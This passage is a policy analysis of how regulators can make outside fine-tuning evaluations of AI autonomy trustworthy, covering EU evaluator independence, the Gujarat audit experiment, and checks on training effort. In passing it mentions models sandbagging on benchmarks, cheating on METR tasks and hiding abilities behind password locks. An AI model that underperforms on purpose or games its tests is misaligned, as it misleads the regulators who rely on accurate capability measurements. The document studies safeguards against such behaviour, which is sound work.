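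The EU's AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on July 15, 2026, and published a report on the workshop on October 21. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the report as the office's current views, which may change. The proposal includes criteria for financial and management independence. It covers only evaluators that developers hire, not the experts the Commission appoints itself, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop.

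If the AI Office refused to rely on tests by evaluators with low scores, its system would work much like accreditation, but it hasn't said it will do this. In November, in another European Commission *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027, it was still asking experts whether a regulator should grade "embedded" evaluators, who get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. It also asked how to count an evaluator's confidential work towards its track record. This matters for fine-tuning because an evaluator that has trained a closed model may not be free to say so.

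The proposal by Brundage and colleagues goes furthest. Besides the accreditation programme, they want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if audits became common, but the proposal would also subject that work to inspection.

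In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary and does not require the evaluator to be accredited.

### The EU's tests of independence

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice, developers who sign the Code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to their own staff. The AI Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators. The AI Office wants these evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

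Read strictly, that would rule out anyone the developer pays. But Appendix 3.5 has the developer appoint the evaluators and provide their resources, so some payment must be acceptable. The AI Office will have to settle how much in its scoring system.

The duty to use an outside evaluator has two exemptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code came out. To claim this, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on a set of light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. These benchmarks are a weak filter for autonomy because they may miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. A model that sandbagged on them could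 also qualify for the exemption and avoid outside evaluation.

The other exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A very demanding accreditation exam is therefore risky, because if only two evaluators in the world can pass it and both are busy, the developer may end up testing its model alone. Brundage and colleagues advise policymakers to monitor the supply of evaluators when they introduce audit requirements. A regulator could also start with an easier exam and raise the standard as more evaluators pass it.

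When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model under Article 92, the developer has no say in the choice. Under Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can issue a public call and keep a standing list of experts, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use the EU's procurement rules.

Article 3 requires the European Commission to check for shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources when it judges whether an expert is independent. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

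The Commission weighs these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. This is probably for the best, because the 12-month look-back would otherwise exclude most people with relevant experience. For example, the Commission would have to consider METR's June 2026 agreement with OpenAI if it wanted METR to test any company's model before the summer of 2027.

A developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if those objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, or if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. The high standard of proof for objections makes it hard for a developer to have an expert dismissed merely for being strict.

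### The access and time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators can often only question a model and read its answers, which rules out fine-tuning. METR's access has improved since its early pilots, but there seems to be no public record of METR, Apollo Research or a similar body fine-tuning a leading closed model before its release.

Outside evaluators have little time even for ordinary testing. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, but it then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

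The table converts these periods into training time, using the earlier example in which one pass of reinforcement learning through 200 practice tasks took about 51 hours. It assumes that training runs day and night and that no time is spent on setup, fixing faults or running the test.

| Case | Calendar time | Complete passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Apollo Research and AISI) | Less than 7 days | 3 at most |
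| GPT-6 Astra (SecureBio) | 6 days | 2 |
| Typical notice, according to Palisade | 10 to 14 days | 4 to 6 |
| Code of Practice, 20 business days | 28 days | 13 |

Even a skilled evaluator would almost certainly under-elicit a model on long tasks if it had less than a week. A lack of time can also lead to overestimates, because an evaluator that can't repeat a surprising run may mistake a fault in the grader for an ability of the model.

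SecureBio disclosed the four days because AEF-1 calls for such disclosures, and it noted that, according to the standard, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Following the standard let readers see how rushed the test was but didn't get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

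Companies have resisted detailed requirements. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to the second draft of the EU Code. The paper names no author, but the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) attributes it to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry on February 10, 2025.

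Microsoft objected that the draft Code expected developers to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing power. It said this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies give selected assessors access with strict security and confidentiality rules. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults.

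Microsoft was right about the existing norms, and longer evaluations cost developers money because they have to assign staff to oversee the evaluators and may have to delay a release. But under a rule that codified those norms, evaluators would have had only a few days and could only have prompted the model. Bug bounties can't replace an autonomy test, because participants can't fine-tune a closed model unless its developer offers a way to do it. The final Code requires "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access, but it still requires that evaluators get time, computing and engineering support.

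### When the tested company chooses the tester

If a developer can choose among several accredited evaluators, it can pick the one whose fine-tuning raises scores least, without asking anyone to cheat. One evaluator might prefer short training runs for sincere technical reasons, and in the 400-task example that would be enough to produce a score of 44% instead of 57%. If other evaluators see that short runs win contracts, they will be tempted to shorten theirs.

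Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough, because an evaluator may still worry about the next contract. They also want evaluators to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions see a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose only clients were the six companies that signed the September document, all paying the same, would get 16.7% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Alternatively, evaluators could take on other clients, or someone other than the developer could pay them.

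Consulting creates a further conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a business arrangement. NPR reported that the two firms did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. Embedded evaluators could be well placed to fine-tune a model if they have access to the training tools, but their employer should then have no stake in how well the model sells.

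An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing it uses. It disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator in that position could judge a developer leniently to get access to its next model.

### The Gujarat experiment

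A large experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor and submit the auditor's report each year.

The state already accredited these auditors. Team members needed relevant degrees, the regulator had to recertify each team every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify an auditor that filed false reports. Yet some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000.

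Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

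- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
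- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged the results over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then averaged those two figures to get a score, which would be zero for a perfect auditor.

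Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran secret back-checks at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. In the back-checks, 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors had apparently made up figures low enough to pass and close enough to the limit to look plausible. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

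The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most. But some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

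Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, back-checks alone would do little if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

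### What would carry over to fine-tuning

The main lesson from Gujarat for an autonomy test is that accreditation alone did not keep auditors honest. Gujarat had certificates, rotation and penalties, but its auditors still misreported on a large scale until someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work. A regulator could do the same for AI by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a common fund financed by a levy on developers.

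Random assignment would be weaker in AI because fewer organisations could do the work. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working for these factories. AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate NPR quotes from Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom. Probably only a few of them could fine-tune a leading model. If three could, a developer might try to stay on good terms with all three, but it could no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

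The flat fee would need changing. Measuring the smoke from a boiler costs about the same each time, but an evaluator can spend almost any amount on training. If the fee had to cover computing, the evaluator would earn more by stopping the training early. The regulator should pay for computing separately and require the evaluator to account for the whole training budget.

Paying for accuracy is also harder to arrange for fine-tuning than for smoke audits. Two people who measure the same smoke with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap is evidence of a bad audit. But the same model can get different scores when competent teams fine-tune it in good faith. A bonus scheme would have to ignore differences of ordinary size, and nobody has yet measured how large those are for long autonomous tasks.

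### Personal ties

Even an evaluator that takes no money from AI developers may employ people with connections to them. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Engineers who used to work for a developer may own shares that they can't easily sell while the company is private, and an evaluator's current staff may hope for a job there.

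Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shut out many skilled people, as they would at a government institute. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor may not own shares in the company, but a recent employee could work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task.

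That is sensible for most technical work but risky for fine-tuning, because the person who runs the training can determine the test result even if someone else signs the report. A former employee could safely advise on the developer's software or repair failed runs, but someone without ties to the company should choose the practice tasks, when to stop training, and which version of the model to test.

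### Reasons to find danger

Evaluators can also have reasons to want a high score. Many people join these organisations because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and donors who share that concern may be more impressed by alarming results than reassuring ones. Alarming results also create demand for more evaluations. The public may blame an evaluator that wrongly calls a model a tool if the model later causes harm, but few people will find out if an evaluator wrongly gets a model restricted, because the model won't be in use and so its use can't reveal the mistake.

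These motives would rarely lead an evaluator to invent results, but they could affect its fine-tuning. An evaluator who expects strong autonomy may treat a score of 44% as a sign that the training was too short and continue until the score reaches 57%, even if that means teaching the model new skills. The Gujarat researchers also describe how an auditor could demand more money from a factory in return for not filing a bad report, which their fixed fee was meant to prevent. An AI evaluator who could extend the training at will could make a similar threat, so the regulator should fix the training budget before the work starts.

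Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on ties to the tested company. Article 3 of the Commission's regulation, for example, is about an expert's independence from AI providers. It would cover an evaluator with a contract from a rival developer, which might want the model restricted, but might not cover one that depends on a donor who campaigns for a ban on autonomous AI. An accreditation body should also ask about donors and campaigning, and check the evaluator's results on the ordinary model in the practical exam. An evaluator that regularly raises that model's score far above what other candidates achieve may be teaching skills to the models it tests.

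## Sharing the work between the parties and checking it

The developer can do part of the fine-tuning and leave the rest to others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers when a public body can let an AI company design a test even though the company's interests differ from the public's. It asks whether the public body would notice if the company's work had failed, and how long that would take. The same question applies to fine-tuning, and the developer can do more of the fine-tuning if bad work is easy to spot.

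No published proposal seems to explain how several parties should share the fine-tuning for an autonomy test. The four arrangements here were put together for this report from proposals about AI testing and auditing in general. The "outsider" in each can be a government institute or an accredited third party.

| Arrangement | Specifies the training | Runs it | Holds the weights | Scores the test |
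|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Outsider | Developer | Developer | Outsider |
| Inspection and repeated runs | Developer | Developer, then the outsider for a sample | Developer | Outsider |
| Outsider on the developer's machines | Outsider | Outsider | Developer | Outsider |
| Two separate teams | Each team | Each team | Developer, and perhaps a second team | Regulator or a third party |

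### Training to a written specification

Here the outsider decides how to train the model and the developer carries out the instructions.

1. The developer gives the regulator a fingerprint of the final weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The outsider sends the practice tasks and a written specification of the method, budget, stopping point and rule for choosing a version.
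3. The developer runs a small pilot and reports what went wrong, and the outsider revises the specification.
4. The developer runs the full training and submits the version that the rule selects.
5. The outsider scores that version on the held-out tasks.

Evaluators' own guidelines cover much of what the specification needs. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study, precautions against leaked test data, and reports of negative as well as positive results. Under METR's (2024) guidelines, evaluators may fix spurious failures even during the final test, but should leave alone any real weakness that remains after a good-faith effort on the development tasks. OpenAI advises evaluators to report their elicitation strategy, the software they used to carry it out, and the budget or effort they allowed.

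A developer that wants a low score can follow every instruction in the specification without trying hard, for example by leaving a fault in the grader unrepaired. A very detailed specification may even make this easier, because the developer's engineers can say they weren't allowed to change anything. The outsider should therefore treat the specification as a minimum, and require the developer to submit a second copy of the model trained with the best methods it uses for its own products. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss improved that model's training by asking for better practice data, but OpenAI was willing to listen, and a developer that wants a low score may not be.

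### Inspecting the logs and repeating a sample

The developer could instead design and run the training itself and have an outsider check it afterwards. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of check in "moderate assurance", the second of their four levels of audit. The auditors read samples of the training and testing logs, examine records of computing use, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. They also develop a statistical signature of the model's behavior to confirm that they are auditing the model the company deploys. Such an audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more, though the estimate is very uncertain.

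Brundage and colleagues propose repeating tests. For an autonomy threshold, an outside party should also repeat training runs, because the result can depend on the training. The developer would record every run, and the outside party would pick some at random, repeat them from the original weights with the same data and settings, and compare the new scores with the original ones.

A small random sample can easily miss a few misreported runs. If the developer made 60 runs and misreported three, an outsider who repeats six at random has only a 28% chance of picking at least one of the three, and would have to repeat 32 for a 90% chance. It makes more sense to always repeat the run that produced the submitted copy, along with any rejected run that scored higher on the development tasks, and to choose only the rest at random.

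Even a perfect repeat of a weak run produces the same weak score. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety policy, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the policy is good enough. Repeating the developer's runs tests only compliance. To test adequacy, the outsider needs a budget to change those runs, for example by training for twice as long or giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. If the longer run raises a score from 44% to 51%, the developer stopped training too early.

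The outsider also depends on the developer for evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the companies building AI control most of the data, logs and model access that evaluations need. Brundage and colleagues accept that moderate assurance won't uncover undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that one of the four largest accounting firms, which have long experience of checking compliance, could share the inspection with an AI evaluation firm that understands the models. They warn that this can blur accountability. The accountants might assume that the evaluators had judged the quality of the training, when the evaluators thought they only had to explain the logs. One of the two firms should therefore sign off on the whole conclusion.

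### Working on the developer's machines

If an outsider runs the training at the developer's site, the weights stay there and the developer no longer controls how much effort goes into it. The regulator would first negotiate access. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies consider negotiating for private evaluators, partly to make them less dependent on the companies. The developer would then provide accounts, its training software and an engineer to answer questions.

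Before fine-tuning the model for the test, the outsider should repeat a fine-tuning run whose result the developer has already recorded. If the new score is much lower, something is wrong with the software or the settings, and the two sides can fix it before continuing. The outsider then trains the model, uses the development tasks to choose a version, and runs the test. If the outsider trained an adapter, which the developer can store separately from the model, the regulator can have it sealed in case of an appeal.

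The outsider still needs the developer's help, and deliberately bad help is hard to prove. An engineer may answer slowly, or not mention that a default setting works badly on large models. If the outsider has 20 working days and two faults take three days each to fix, the fixes use up 30% of the time, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the delay was intentional.

The outsider should record each request for help and how long the answer took, and the regulator should add the lost time to the deadline. If the training still isn't finished, the regulator should call the test incomplete rather than accept a low score. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A regulator should be more hesitant to do that when equipment breaks, since large computing clusters often fail without anyone causing it.

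### Two teams and the higher score

The regulator could also have two teams fine-tune the model separately. These might be the developer and an institute, or two outside teams. Both would start from the same weights, with the same practice tasks and budget limit, and could not share settings or results until each had submitted its fine-tuned copy. The regulator would then test both copies on the same held-out tasks and use the higher valid score rather than the average, because a low score may only mean that one team failed to bring out the model's ability.

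Suppose a model has enough ability to reach the pass mark, and each team has a 60% chance of bringing it out. One team working alone misses it 40% of the time. Two independent teams both miss it

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

of the time. But if the second team copies the first team's method, it fails whenever the first team does, so the miss rate stays at 40% and the regulator has paid twice. Real teams would probably be somewhere in between. If the second team in effect copies the first in half of all cases, the miss rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 16% = 28%.

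Teams can duplicate each other's work without communicating. They may buy demonstrations from the same contractor, follow the same published method or use the developer's training software with the same faulty default setting. Brundage and colleagues ask for several teams "with no shared dependencies" only at their highest level of assurance, which they thought might become possible in late 2027. A regulator should ask both teams where their data, software and staff came from, without waiting for everything else that level requires.

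Governments have some experience dividing up tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in a joint exercise on languages and cybersecurity, Japan's institute ran its own tests while Singapore's ran the main ones. Separate fine-tuning would be harder to arrange because both teams would need permission to train the model.

The parties need to define "valid" before anyone sees the scores. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% chance of success. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it discarded them. If two teams' copies cheat at different rates, the rule on cheating could decide which copy scores higher.

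Taking the higher score also raises the number of false alarms. Suppose each team's copy would complete 48% of all tasks of this kind, just below the pass mark of 50%. On a test of 400 tasks, each copy has about a 23% chance of reaching the mark by luck. If the two results are independent, the chance that at least one copy reaches it is about 40%. The increase would be smaller than this because the copies face the same tasks, so their results would be partly correlated.

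If only one copy reaches the mark, the regulator could retest it on 400 new tasks and count the result only if it reaches the mark again. On the same assumptions, this would cut the chance of a false alarm from about 40% to 13%, and a copy that really completes 57% of such tasks would almost always succeed again. But the regulator would need a second set of held-out tasks, which could take years of expert labour to write.

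A retest doesn't help if one team has taught the model new skills, because the copy will have those skills in the second test too. This matters most if a team wants the model restricted. Countries might use these tests to reassure one another about their AI systems, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how to verify them. Two rival governments could each supply a team. They would be unlikely to collude, but each would have a reason to train the other's models too hard. Both teams therefore need a maximum amount of training as well as a minimum.

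### What evidence of effort can show

A regulator needs to be able to tell a serious attempt at fine-tuning from a token one, whoever does it. Company policies are little help with this. When Stelling and colleagues graded a policy that listed fine-tuning, they noted that it could have included specifics such as the computing power used.

Computing is the easiest of these to check. For imitation training that changes every weight, a common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

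C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 billion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²¹ operations. A processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 4,200 hours. If a developer claims to have done this training in 400 processor-hours, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If it reports 20,000 hours, the inspector should ask what happened in the rest.

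Heavy use of computing power is weak evidence that a developer tried hard to fine-tune a model, since the developer can waste any amount of it on a reward that teaches the model nothing. Light use is still good evidence of low effort.

The number of runs is more informative if the record includes the failures. A team that changed the reward five times after poor results was probably making a real effort. The developer could register each run with the regulator before starting it, so that it can't later leave the ones it dislikes out of the record. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pre-registration for some of developers' internal tests, and registering training runs would extend that idea.

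The developer could still rehearse in secret, find out which settings fail, and register only the ones that do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare the computing a company used with the work it declared, but say this is difficult to do well. It would be especially difficult for fine-tuning. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took about 500 times as many processor-hours as the fine-tuning run in the example, so a few secret rehearsals would be easy to overlook in a large company's accounts.

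Two learning curves can show the inspector what kind of failure occurred, one for the reward on the practice tasks and one for the score on separate development tasks. If the reward rises but the development score doesn't, the model is probably memorising the practice tasks or exploiting the grader. If neither moves, the run may be broken or the tasks may be too hard to produce any successes, and a short run on easier tasks can help tell which. The inspector should see the curves for every run, because a developer could otherwise show a flat one and leave out one that was still rising.

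The best check is probably a password-locked reference model, like those in the accreditation exam suggested earlier. The developer must use the same training method on the reference model and on its own model. If the method recovers most of the reference model's hidden ability but hardly improves the developer's model, the developer's low score becomes more credible. If the method recovers little of the hidden ability, the regulator can reject the score without proving that anyone cheated.

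The developer will know which model is the reference, so it could train that one carefully and its own model badly. To prevent this, the inspector should compare the code, settings and computing power used for both, and ask for a reason for each difference. The lock should also be hard to undo, because a method that works only on an ordinary lock might fail on a model that hides its ability in some other way. *The Elicitation Game* describes locked models with extra training, called circuit-breaking, that makes them more resistant to elicitation.

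### What a signed statement adds

An inspector can't see everything, so the regulator should also make the developer sign a statement. Auditors in other industries routinely collect such statements from managers, and Homewood and colleagues list them among the least confidential kinds of evidence a reviewer can use.

AI evaluators have tried something similar. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions about GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities weren't misleading.

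A signed statement can cover facts that only the developer knows, such as whether another team in the company has achieved a higher score. It also makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody asked. But it adds little if the developer has avoided finding out, because a company that never seriously fine-tuned its model can truthfully sign that it knows of no higher score.

The questions should therefore cover what the developer did as well as what it believes. The statement could give the highest score any version reached on similar tasks, the number of runs (including unregistered ones) and the computing they used, and any instruction to limit the training. The engineers who ran the training should answer the same questions in private. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or would profit from a model's release, and recommend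 anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection.

The regulator can also punish a false statement. Poor training is hard to distinguish from bad luck, but a signed claim of 40 runs is false if there were only four. The European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is enough for a fine.

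### Whether the fine is large enough

The EU has no pass mark for autonomy, but its maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover can show how much a penalty might deter. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion, so the largest possible fine is €600 million. The regulator audits 20% of tests, and an audit has a 50% chance of detecting deliberate under-elicitation. The expected fine is then at most

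€600 million × 0.2 × 0.5 = €60 million.

A developer that cares only about money would be deterred only if passing the test were worth less than €60 million. Passing could easily be worth more, since a leading model may earn billions. The real threshold is probably lower, because regulators seldom impose the maximum penalty.

Raising the fine would help, but raising the chance of getting caught may be easier. If the regulator audited every test and detected 80% of cheating, the expected fine would be up to €480 million. If it also withdrew the pass whenever it found cheating, and did so before the developer had earned anything from the model, the developer would keep its gain only 20% of the time, and cheating would pay only if passing was worth more than €2.4 billion.

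Auditing every test that thoroughly would be expensive, so the regulator could audit every model that scores just below the pass mark but only a random sample of those that score far below it. It shouldn't announce exactly where "just below" begins, because a developer could then train its model to score slightly under that line.
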